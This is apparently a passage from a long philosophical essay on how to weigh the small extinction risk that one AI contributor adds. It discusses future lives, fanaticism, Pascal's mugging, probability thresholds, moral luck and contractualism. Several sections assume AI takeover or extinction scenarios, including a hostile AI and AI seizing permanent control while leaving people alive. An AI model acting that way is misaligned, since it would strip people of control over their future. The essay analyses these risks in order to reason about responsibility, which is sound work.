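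If that technology is AI, the stakes depend on the direction of a contributor's work. The enormous future is possible only if somebody eventually builds advanced AI safely, so someone who uses 10⁵² to condemn an AI researcher must also ask whether the research makes the safe version more likely. Another commenter thought humanity could become nearly impossible to wipe out by spreading to several star systems. That might protect people from asteroids and plagues, but presumably not from a hostile AI, which could travel between stars too.

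### How many people there would be

The third mistake on Thorstad's list concerns population size. Estimates such as Bostrom's start with the number of people a planet or galaxy could support, but people often choose to have fewer children than they could. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

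Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average birth rate eventually settles at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation is smaller than the last, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe happens. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore mean an expected loss of 20,000 to 30,000 of those lives. At 1.8 children per woman, the total is still about 30 billion. Thorstad disagrees with people who expect groups with large families to reverse the decline. He argues that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size.

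Even if humanity settles other stars, it may do so slowly. Thorstad modifies a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. If each new colony took a thousand years to grow before sending settlers five light-years further, they would spread twenty times more slowly. By any given date, they would have reached a volume of space 20³, or 8,000, times smaller.

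Ord thinks the number of people a place could support is a rough but defensible guide, and probably a better one than extending today's birth rates for millions of years. He doubts that including the possibility of a permanent population collapse would change the average much. He is right about the arithmetic, since a 99 percent chance of 25 billion future people and a 1 percent chance of 10¹⁶ give an average of about 10¹⁴, almost all of it from the unlikely case. But the estimate then depends on whether that chance is 1 percent or one in a million, and demographers have no data that could show which is correct.

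These corrections also make the dispute about possible people more important. With a 1 percent risk per century and ten billion lives per century, future people outweigh the living if preventing a life counts for more than about 0.8 percent of a death. If only 25 billion more people will ever be born, the threshold is 32 percent. At that level, reasonable people can disagree about whether *w* is high enough for most of the estimate to come from people not yet born.

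### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The probability and the number of lives have to describe the same event. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An AI that took permanent control but left people alive might cause few deaths, so multiplying the probability of that outcome by eight billion would count survivors as dead.

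The remedy is to treat each outcome separately. Suppose that a contributor adds one in a million to P(doom), and that this increase consists of a 25 percent share of extinction, a 15 percent share of collapses that kill half the population and a 60 percent share of takeovers without mass death. The expected deaths are

(0.25 × 8,000) + (0.15 × 4,000) + (0.60 × 0) = 2,600,

less than a third of the usual figure. P(doom) can also leave deaths out. If an AI disaster killed a billion people and humanity fully recovered, many people would not call that doom at all.

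The broader definition may be better for counting future lives. Thorstad models only extinction, but he observes that, on many views, other existential catastrophes would also leave little of value. Suppose the collapses in the example are temporary, while a takeover destroys as much of the future as extinction would. Then 85 percent of the increase in P(doom) threatens the 10¹⁶ future lives, and the expected loss is 8.5 billion lives, close to the 10 billion in the first table. So a P(doom) that greatly overstates the deaths may still give nearly the right estimate of the loss of future lives. That depends on what life under a permanent takeover would be like. People kept as comfortable pets would lose their freedom, but they might have long lives and many children.

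### Whether surviving AI systems would count

If AI killed all humans, the AI systems might survive. Bostrom, quoted by Thorstad, defines an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. AI built on Earth could qualify as such life. Killing every human would then be an existential catastrophe only if it also destroyed that potential, for instance because the machines felt nothing or were miserable.

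Anyone who counts 10⁴⁶ lives, most of them digital, assumes that a computer could support a life worth living, so they can't consistently dismiss surviving AI systems merely because they are machines. But those systems may not be conscious, and AI that didn't value happiness would have no particular reason to create happy minds. If there were a 10 percent chance that the survivors would have lives as good and as numerous as those of the digital people they replaced, the expected loss of future lives would fall by a tenth. If they might instead suffer on the same scale, the expected loss would grow.

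Thorstad thinks concern for digital minds could, surprisingly, lead someone who wants as many good lives as possible to care more about the safety of digital populations than about that of humans. Digital populations could be designed to value expansion, so they might fill the space available to them far more readily than humans would. He leaves readers to decide what to make of this. Either way, human extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive, and the happiness of digital minds would not compensate them.

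### Arguing from living people alone

Häggström thinks longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, has a lot going for it. But he now considers future lives an "impractical detour" when arguing for action on AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill us and everyone we love by 2030. His choice is sensible because the 8,000 expected deaths don't depend on the total view, a forecast of the birth rate or whether computers can be conscious. If multiplying the probability by the stakes is legitimate, those deaths are enough to answer an engineer who says a one-in-a-million risk is too small to matter.

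When the risk is much smaller, the expected harm is large only if future people are counted. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction causes almost no expected deaths among the living, but with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. The claim that reducing extinction risk matters far more than any other cause usually depends on counting future people as well.

Leaving out future people is not always the cautious choice. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive, and in many of its models even a high chance of catastrophe is acceptable. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend this perspective as the correct one, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

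Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to this restriction. He says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis has no place for that preference. He also thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. His objection doesn't contradict his own focus on the living, because his argument for restraint succeeds without counting future people, while counting them could reverse Bostrom's result.

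In the earlier example, getting AI a year sooner saves 60 million of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If preventing a future life counts as much as a death, and a trillion future lives are at stake, a reduction of 0.006 percentage points is enough. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction of six in a billion is enough.

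## When tiny probabilities of vast harms should stop guiding decisions

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a risk can be extraordinarily small and still cause thousands of expected losses. Compare two risks:

10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

8 × 10⁻¹³ × 10¹⁶ = 8,000.

One in a million is about the chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, and eight in 10¹³ is about the chance of 40 heads in a row. If we assume for simplicity that losing a future life is as bad as a death, someone who always multiplies the probability by the stakes must treat the two risks alike. Yet many people who would refuse the one-in-a-million risk find it hard to care about the other.

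*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines *fanaticism* as the view that any chance, however tiny, of something good enough is better than any certain good. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. A bednet charity will certainly save one life with the money. A research project will almost certainly achieve nothing, but has a tiny chance of discovering how to run blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. If the project could create enough happy lives, a fanatic prefers it even when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. For harms, fanaticism implies that a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse than any certain harm.

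Anyone who lets tiny probabilities of vast harms guide their decisions is easy to rob. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a stranger who threatens that, unless Smith hands over his wallet, he will order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people. Smith doesn't believe the threat but can't rule it out completely. If there is one chance in a billion that it is real, refusing causes several expected deaths, which is worse than losing a wallet. If the chance is one in a hundred billion, the stranger can raise the stakes by counting all the future people who would never be born. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any worldly reward.

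Fanaticism would also make it hard to leave the house. With 10⁴⁶ future lives at stake, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe, less than Häggström accepts when he crosses a street, comes to 10¹⁶ expected losses. (Staying at home might set off a catastrophe too, so the net figure is anyone's guess.)

### One-in-a-million risks in ordinary life

Lewis points out in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely take precautions against risks of around one in a million, and nobody calls them fanatical. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of it. Pilots still train for engine failure in simulators and plan before each flight what to do if an engine stops during take-off, even though a pilot who skipped the training would probably never have an accident as a result. Astronomers look for asteroids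 big enough to be "planet killers", although the chance of a collision is about one in a million to one in ten million per century.

Lewis's defense of taking small probabilities seriously covers only those of about one in a million or more. He thinks a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ may reasonably bring Pascal's mugging to mind, but 10⁻² definitely should not. His examples therefore support taking the one-in-a-million risk of extinction seriously, but not the risk of 8 in 10¹³.

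*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, answers a similar argument by Greaves and MacAskill. They observed that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that wearing a helmet or a seat belt is hardly fanatical. The essay replies that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so the example doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices for equally small chances. Drivers also don't decide mile by mile whether to wear one. Wearing a seat belt is a policy for reducing a much larger risk, the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which is about 1 in 100.

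Both replies also have some force against Lewis. A pilot's briefing takes minutes, and airlines operate millions of flights a year. His asteroid example is harder to answer because the chance stays tiny even over a century, but searching for asteroids costs each taxpayer very little.

An AI engineer who leaves the industry gives up more than a driver who fastens a seat belt, but the engineer's sacrifice is smaller relative to the harm each might prevent. Even if leaving were as bad for the engineer as dying, which it surely isn't, the engineer would be giving up one life when eight billion are at stake. The same fraction of a driver's remaining 40 years is about a sixth of a second, less time than it takes to fasten a seat belt. The essay is right that the comparison with seat belts can't justify unlimited sacrifices, but the sacrifice in changing careers is limited.

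### The chance of a disaster and the chance of changing it

Pascal's mugger threatens something that almost certainly won't happen. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone can't dismiss extinction as that unlikely. For them, the only tiny probability is that of one contributor changing the outcome.

Whether the worry about fanaticism applies to the engineer therefore depends on what the worry is. If people object to letting far-fetched stories guide their choices, it doesn't apply, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is not far-fetched. If they object to giving something up when one person's choice will almost certainly make no difference, it does apply, but it also applies to voters and to inspectors who check buildings that would probably have stood anyway.

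Some ways of ignoring small probabilities don't help the engineer. Suppose the engineer ignores every outcome with a probability below one in 10,000. The probability of extinction is 10 percent if the engineer stays out of AI and 10.0001 percent if the engineer joins. Both figures are far above the threshold, so extinction stays in the calculation and joining still adds 8,000 expected deaths. To justify leaving those deaths out, the engineer would have to ignore small chances of *making a difference*, which is a separate rule and needs its own defence.

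### The devil's bargain

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing to be a fanatic also has drawbacks. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8 percent, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. To avoid this, the person would have to refuse at least one exchange that looks like a good deal.

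Someone who accepts the whole series is *reckless*, in a sense almost identical to fanaticism. Someone who stops is *timid*, because at some point they refuse a slightly lower probability no matter how many extra years the devil offers in return. The only other option is to deny that betterness is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all of these positions hard to accept, though they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

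A similar series for harms leads to the engineer's case without such enormous numbers. It starts with two certain deaths, then repeatedly halves the probability and triples the number of deaths, giving a 50 percent chance of six deaths, a 25 percent chance of 18, and so on. After 20 steps there is about a one-in-a-million chance of almost seven billion deaths. If every step makes things worse, and betterness is transitive, this final risk is worse than killing two people for certain. Anyone who disagrees should be able to say roughly where in the series tripling the deaths stops making up for halving the probability. The argument is a good reply to someone who thinks the risk is negligible, but it doesn't prove that the risk is as bad as thousands of certain deaths.

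Recklessness leads to trouble when the possible gains have no limit. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Every possible prize is finite but the expected value is infinite, so a player who maximises expected value would swap any prize for another round. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem unless it gives up an even more plausible principle. They also show, with a few weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

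### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism seems wrong, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. People who treat those two probabilities alike may also misjudge a probability of 10⁻¹³.

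He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to irrational choices. Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number, and judges that the gamble is no better than the sure thing, however large the number is. This person wants the world to contain as much good as possible over its whole history. That history includes the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists still know little about, so the total is uncertain, perhaps by millions of lives' worth of good.

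Saving one life determines whether the world reaches a given total only if everything else falls short of that total by less than one life, which is very unlikely when the uncertainty covers millions of lives. The gamble, if it succeeds, makes the difference whenever the shortfall is no larger than its enormous prize. Wilkinson shows that with some kinds of wide uncertainty, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, whatever that total is. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better, so in these cases the person should choose the gamble.

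But suppose years of digging would reveal exactly how much good the Indus Valley contained. Whatever the answer, the person would go back to judging the gamble no better than the certain life. It seems irrational to prefer an option while knowing that any possible discovery would end that preference. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism.

The argument depends on caring about the total amount of good in history. A contributor who considers only the difference their own work makes can ignore what happened in the Indus Valley, although Beckstead and Thomas note that philosophers have raised objections to that approach too. A person can also accept the argument without weighing every risk exactly in proportion to its probability, because Wilkinson is arguing against people who, at some probability, would refuse to trade a guaranteed good for any prize, however large.

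### Limits on value, and aversion to risk

Perhaps there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If so, a mugger can't go on raising the stakes forever. Suppose that *n* deaths are as bad as

*n* × *K* / (*n* + *K*)

separate deaths, where *K* is ten billion. Small numbers of deaths then count almost in full, but no number of deaths counts for more than ten billion. The rule separates the two risks from the start of the section:

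| Harm | Expected losses | Weight with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 certain deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| one in a million, 8 billion lives | 8,000 | 4,444 |
| 8 in 10¹³, 10¹⁶ lives | 8,000 | 0.008 |

With a limit on value, the last of the eight billion victims counts for less than a third as much as the first, and it is hard to explain to that person why their death matters less. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that such a limit makes our choices depend on distant events we can't affect. If 100 billion people had already died in a catastrophe in another galaxy, and those deaths counted towards the limit, 8,000 deaths on Earth would count for only about 66.

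Aversion to risk is a reason to refuse gambles on tiny chances of huge gains, but it makes a small chance of disaster matter more. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of avoiding them. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction leaves a 0.999999 chance of survival, and squaring this gives about 0.999998. The disaster gets twice its usual weight, so the 8,000 expected deaths count as 16,000. To give a small chance of disaster less than its usual weight, a person would have to be attracted to risk, which seems a strange attitude to have towards human extinction.

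### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable cases as if they had zero probability. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended such a rule in 2019. An online *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* lists two older thresholds. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, because most people ignore that chance. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Either threshold would allow someone to ignore a one-in-a-million risk. Monton, who thinks the choice is partly subjective, uses a threshold of about 5 in 10¹⁶, which is too low to exclude even the risk of 8 in 10¹³.

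Buffon's reason is weak when applied to extinction. A 56-year-old man who doesn't think about dying today is ignoring only his own death, perhaps because he can do little about it. He could reasonably worry more about a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies today.

The result of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who believe they must never kill civilians and who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he must not fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit either a building with 99 people inside or one with 101, and each outcome has a 0.2 percent chance. She ignores both possibilities and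 fires. An AI company could likewise list a thousand ways its model might kill everyone and ignore each one as too unlikely.

A more careful rule ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends. Doris could not split up her risk under this rule, because it adds together the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. But Beckstead and Thomas show that it produces absurd results near the threshold. A chance of one death just above the threshold would be worse than a chance of 10⁸⁰ deaths just below it. The rule also doesn't help an engineer who thinks extinction has a 10 percent probability, because the worst 10 percent of outcomes is too large a share to ignore.

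Barrington adds that a person who ignores small probabilities stops caring how small they are. An engineer whose work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone could reduce that chance to one in a trillion with five minutes' effort. If both chances are below the threshold for ignoring a risk, the engineer has no reason to make the effort, no matter how many people would die.

Smith thinks these rules go wrong partly because they measure risk by probability alone. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a small chance of killing someone on the way. But they would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one marked ticket means death, even if there were so many tickets that a death was less likely than on the drive. Smith suggests that the two deaths differ in how *normal* they would be. A fatal crash on a short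 drive requires something to go badly wrong, such as the brakes failing, while drawing the marked ticket is as normal as drawing any other. He calls risk measured this way *normic risk*.

If Smith is right, a contributor has to ask what would need to go wrong for their work to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe may resemble the crash if the company understands its model well and several independent safeguards would all have to fail. But if nobody knows what aims the training will produce, a dangerous model could be as normal a result as a safe one, and releasing it would be closer to the lottery. Evan Hubinger has remarked that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that its case is closer to the lottery. On this view, the company could not ignore the danger merely because its probability is low.

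Another, more practical reason to ignore small risks is that nobody has time to think about all of them. This is a good reason not to search for remote risks or spend an afternoon on a mugger's story, but it doesn't excuse an engineer who ignores a risk after noticing it and working out that it may cause 8,000 expected deaths. Investigating that risk properly would be worthwhile even if it took a month.

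### When everyone ignores their own part

Suppose that 100,000 people contribute to AI and each adds one in a million to the chance of extinction. If their parts simply add up, the total is

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1,

or 10 percent. (If the parts are independent risks, it is about 9.5 percent.) If every contributor ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, each of them ignores their own part and nobody takes account of a 10 percent risk.

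Parfit's example of reactor components raised this problem for one risk that someone takes many times. Pruss (2022) proposes ignoring small probabilities only when choosing a policy, not in each separate decision. An engineer who makes 1,000 decisions, each adding one in a billion to the risk, would then consider the total of one in a million. That total is still below Buffon's threshold, so this solution is not enough when other people make the other decisions.

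The *Summary* of Kosonen's paper illustrates the wider problem with an asteroid heading for Earth. People could launch many defences, each with a small cost and a very small chance of working. If everyone ignores chances that small, nobody launches anything, although enough launches would almost certainly stop the asteroid. If each launch had a one-in-a-million chance of working, 4.6 million independent launches would have a 99 percent chance of stopping the asteroid. Kosonen argues that, plausibly, people should consider the chance that the whole group makes a difference. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reaches a similar conclusion about a $10 donation that is part of a much larger effort to prevent extinction.

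A commenter on the summary objected that one person does not control what the others do. If the rest of the group launches nothing, one more defence still has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. The commenter asks why someone who cares only about people's welfare should consider the probability of a joint action they can't choose. One could answer that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them, but the commenter can't choose everyone else's rules either.

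The commenter is right that the group's chance of success is not an effect of one person's choice. But this is a problem for the threshold, and it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Someone who multiplies the probability by the stakes already has reason to take a one in a million chance seriously, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Only people who disregard that number need to appeal to the group. If a rule leads well-meaning people to accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, when each of them would gladly make a small sacrifice to reduce it, the rule needs a better justification than that small probabilities are inconvenient to work with.

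The rule might still be acceptable if someone else considered the total risk. A company with 1,000 such employees adds 0.1 percent to the risk, ten times Buffon's threshold, so the rule would let each employee ignore the risk but not the chief executive. Employees who rely on this reasoning should check that the chief executive is considering the total.

Adding up the chances across many cases doesn't make the mugger's argument work. If strangers who claim magical powers threaten a million people, and the claims could be true only if magic exists, the chance that at least one claim is true may be hardly higher than the chance that a particular one is. The total for AI is large because many people think the danger itself is likely.

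Similarly, Kosonen points out in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities for each individual may not match ignoring them for a population. Suppose one product gives every person on Earth a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, which risk analysts call a *micromort*. It will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people. Another product has a single one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person faces one micromort from either product, so no one has a personal reason to prefer the second. Yet someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances can sell the second product, which might end humanity, but not the first.

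### Distrust of the number itself

People often dismiss an expected loss because they don't trust the probability, which is compatible with thinking that we should multiply. Suppose that an engineer calculates a 10⁻¹² chance that their work causes extinction, or 0.008 expected deaths. There is one chance in 10,000 that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the real chance is one in a million. The mistake alone contributes

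10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or 0.8 expected deaths, a hundred times the calculated figure. An estimate that low is credible only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly sound.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this difficulty. Before the first test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and three of them investigated. Häggström notes that they found this very unlikely but ended their report by admitting that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. The project tested the bomb in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not, and for them much of the remaining risk was that the calculation might be wrong.

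The possibility of a mistake can also reverse the direction of an estimate. Suppose the contributor estimates that their work adds the risk of 8 in 10¹³, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have misunderstood the situation and the work reduces the risk by one in a billion. That possibility lowers the expected risk by 10⁻¹², which is more than the estimated increase. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the 8,000 expected losses become about 2,000 expected lives saved. The same possibility would barely change an estimate of one in a million.

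There is a good reason to treat a risk of 8 in 10¹³ differently from a risk of one in a million, even if we still multiply probabilities by stakes. Nobody can know that their work adds 8 in 10¹³ to the risk of extinction rather than adding 10⁻¹⁰, adding nothing, or slightly reducing it. One in a million is also hard to establish, but someone can at least argue for it from the size of the total risk and the number of people involved.

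We can also answer many muggers by doubting them. A stranger who threatens to kill ten times as many people is usually less believable. If the chance that he is telling the truth falls by more than a factor of ten, the bigger threat carries fewer expected deaths than the smaller one. Credibility isn't guaranteed to fall this fast, so the theoretical problem remains, but an honest estimate will often give the bigger threat less weight than the mugger hopes.

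### Serious weight without a final verdict

Häggström thinks his own figure of 8,000 expected deaths stands on "shaky grounds", because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. So he gives the figure serious weight but doesn't let it settle the decision by itself, and he won't say exactly how large a benefit would justify the risk.

One might try to make this more precise by averaging over theories. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that multiplying probability by stakes is correct, and a 50 percent chance that one-in-a-million risks count for nothing, could treat the 8,000 deaths as 4,000. Even with only 1 percent confidence in multiplying, the figure would be 80, which is still a powerful reason against an action. But this method leads back to fanaticism when the stakes are large enough. With the same 1 percent confidence,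 a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing 10⁴⁶ lives still counts as 10¹⁴ expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles uncertainty about theories in this way, and gives any credence to recklessness, must be reckless too.

Häggström's position therefore depends on judgment rather than a formula. That makes it vague, but the precise rules all have consequences that are hard to accept. His position is also easier to apply to people alive today than to 10⁴⁶ possible people. Pilots and engineers already work to reduce one-in-a-million risks, and a contributor who gives serious weight to a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would need a substantial benefit to outweigh it.

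He thinks the AI companies are taking a double-digit risk, and no theory of tiny probabilities excuses a risk that large. He also warns against approving releases one at a time. If people accepted an independent 2 percent chance of extinction from each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He wants developers to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small.

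## Whether causing expected deaths is as blameworthy as killing

An AI contributor could accept that their work causes 8,000 expected deaths and still object to being compared with someone who has killed 8,000 people. Three imaginary people help test the comparison. Ruth poisons a city's water, knowing that this will kill 8,000 people, and it does. Leo spends a year working on an AI system, knowing that his work adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies, and nothing bad happens. Max does the same as Leo, but his work is decisive and everyone dies.

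| | Expected deaths at the time of the choice | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Leo | 8,000 | 0 |
| Max | 8,000 | 8 billion |

It is hard to believe that blame depends only on expected deaths, which would make all three equally to blame, or only on actual deaths, which would make Leo innocent and Max a million times as guilty as Ruth.

### Blame and luck

Leo and Max differ only in their luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed such differences in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), where one example is a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has merely been careless. He was equally careless in both cases and had no control over whether a child appeared. Nagel thought we believe both that people are to blame only for what they control and that the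 driver who kills a child has done something much worse than the one who doesn't. These beliefs conflict, and he did not think we could comfortably give up either.

In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. One gunman kills his target, while another fires the same shot with the same intention but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Zimmerman thinks the two are equally blameworthy, though only the first is to blame for a death. By the same reasoning, Max is no more blameworthy than Leo, though Max is to blame for eight billion deaths and Leo for none.

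A case in Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) supports this view. Alf buys a packet of sugar and puts some in another person's tea, with no way of knowing that the packet contains poison. Alf is blameless, because all his evidence suggested that the sugar was harmless. Since the terrible result doesn't make Alf guilty, it is hard to see how Leo could be innocent just because his act turned out to be harmless.

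Results may still affect what a person owes to others. If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills a child, he owes the parents something, and it would be strange if he felt no worse than the other driver. This explains much of why we react differently to the two drivers, even though neither made a worse choice than the other.

When the risk is extinction, we also have a practical reason to judge people by the risk they take. If Max's work kills everyone, nobody is left to blame him. The only contributors anyone can judge for risking extinction are those who, like Leo, did not cause it, so blaming people only for results would excuse all of them.

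Zimmerman takes his argument further than most people would. If luck can't affect how blameworthy someone is, then a rejected engineer who would have done Leo's work if the laboratory had hired them is as much to blame as Leo. One can avoid this conclusion by blaming people only for choices they actually made, since the rejected engineer never got to make Leo's choice.

Ruth and Leo are harder to compare because they made different choices. Ruth knows that people will die, while Leo is almost certain that nobody will. Most of us would blame Leo far less, even though the expected deaths are equal. Bressler's central estimate is that the average American's lifetime emissions cause 0.29 deaths. If blame were proportional to expected deaths, causing those emissions would be nearly a third as blameworthy as killing someone.

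But Leo's near-certainty is only a partial defence. Imagine a man who presses a button because he likes the noise it makes, even though pressing it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He too is almost certain that nobody will die, and he deserves severe blame. The 8,000 expected deaths measure how strong a reason each of them had to refrain. Their blame for acting anyway also depends on what they knew and why they did it.

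### One micromort each

Nobody is to blame for taking a risk they were entitled to take, so we also need to know whether Leo did anything wrong. One way to find out is to ask what complaint the people he put at risk could make. He exposed each of eight billion people to one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is about the risk of driving 500 miles. Popular estimates for a parachute jump are around ten micromorts. Since about 60 million people die each year, the average person faces about 20 micromorts a day from all causes. For someone with 40 years left to live, one micromort is an expected loss of 21 minutes.

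Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, consider such complaints one person at a time. They hold that an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann, because no single headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers and they can't combine their complaints.

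Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the *ex ante* approach, which weighs each person's complaint before the outcome is known and discounts it by the improbability of the harm. In one of Frick's examples, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, independently of the others.

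Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. On these values, the second vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, so it is the better choice for each child considered alone. Frick would use it, even though about 1,000 children will die. We could tell each family that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew.

This method favors Leo because it compares his complaint with each of the eight billion others separately. A rule against his work would end his career, while each other person can complain only of an expected loss of 21 minutes, so his complaint is stronger in every comparison.

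The rival *ex post* approach judges an act by how badly the worst-affected person will fare. The second vaccine will almost certainly fail to protect some child, who will die of the virus, and that child's complaint is much stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. The approach doesn't necessarily imply that Leo acts wrongly, because the risk he creates will probably kill nobody.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines automated guns pointed at 40 million Californians, each with an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is one, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will die. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should therefore count the worst-off person's complaint at 63 percent of its full strength. If all the guns were connected to a single trigger with a one-in-40-million chance of firing,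 the expected number of deaths would still be one, but the worst-off person's complaint would count at only one 40-millionth of its full strength.

Leo's risk is like the single trigger. The table compares it with giving everyone on Earth a separate micromort:

| | Each person's complaint beforehand | Complaint of the worst-off person, discounted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight billion separate risks | a millionth of a death | almost a full death | 8,000 |
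| one shared risk | a millionth of a death | a millionth of a death | 8,000 |

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about preventing catastrophes. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or fund AI research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but each citizen has only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved by it. Curran argues that the citizens' claims are extremely weak on both approaches, so someone who refuses to add up small claims should help the patients. But her philanthropist is deciding whom to help, while Leo is creating a danger, and people who think we may leave small risks in place can still object when someone imposes one.

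An ex post contractualist could condemn Leo by refusing to discount a person's complaint about dying just because the death was unlikely, but this would also condemn almost everything else. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a version of this dilemma, in which a contractualist who considers actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. The only simple way to give Leo's risk its full weight is to add the complaints together, which contractualists reject because of cases like Ann's.

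Their better reply is that the theory tests principles, not single acts. The principle Leo needs would also permit other people to do what he does. If all 100,000 contributors in the earlier example do so, everyone on Earth bears a 10 percent chance of death. The expected loss is then four years of life per person rather than 21 minutes, and people could reasonably reject a principle that exposes them to that loss. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under, and those risks come from the whole industry.

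The weakness of this reply is that the size of the complaint depends on how we describe the principle. A rule for one company's engineers might expose people to a thousand micromorts, while a rule that let all eight billion people each add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would make extinction almost certain. Still, a principle that covered only Leo would look like special pleading.

### Repeating a small risk

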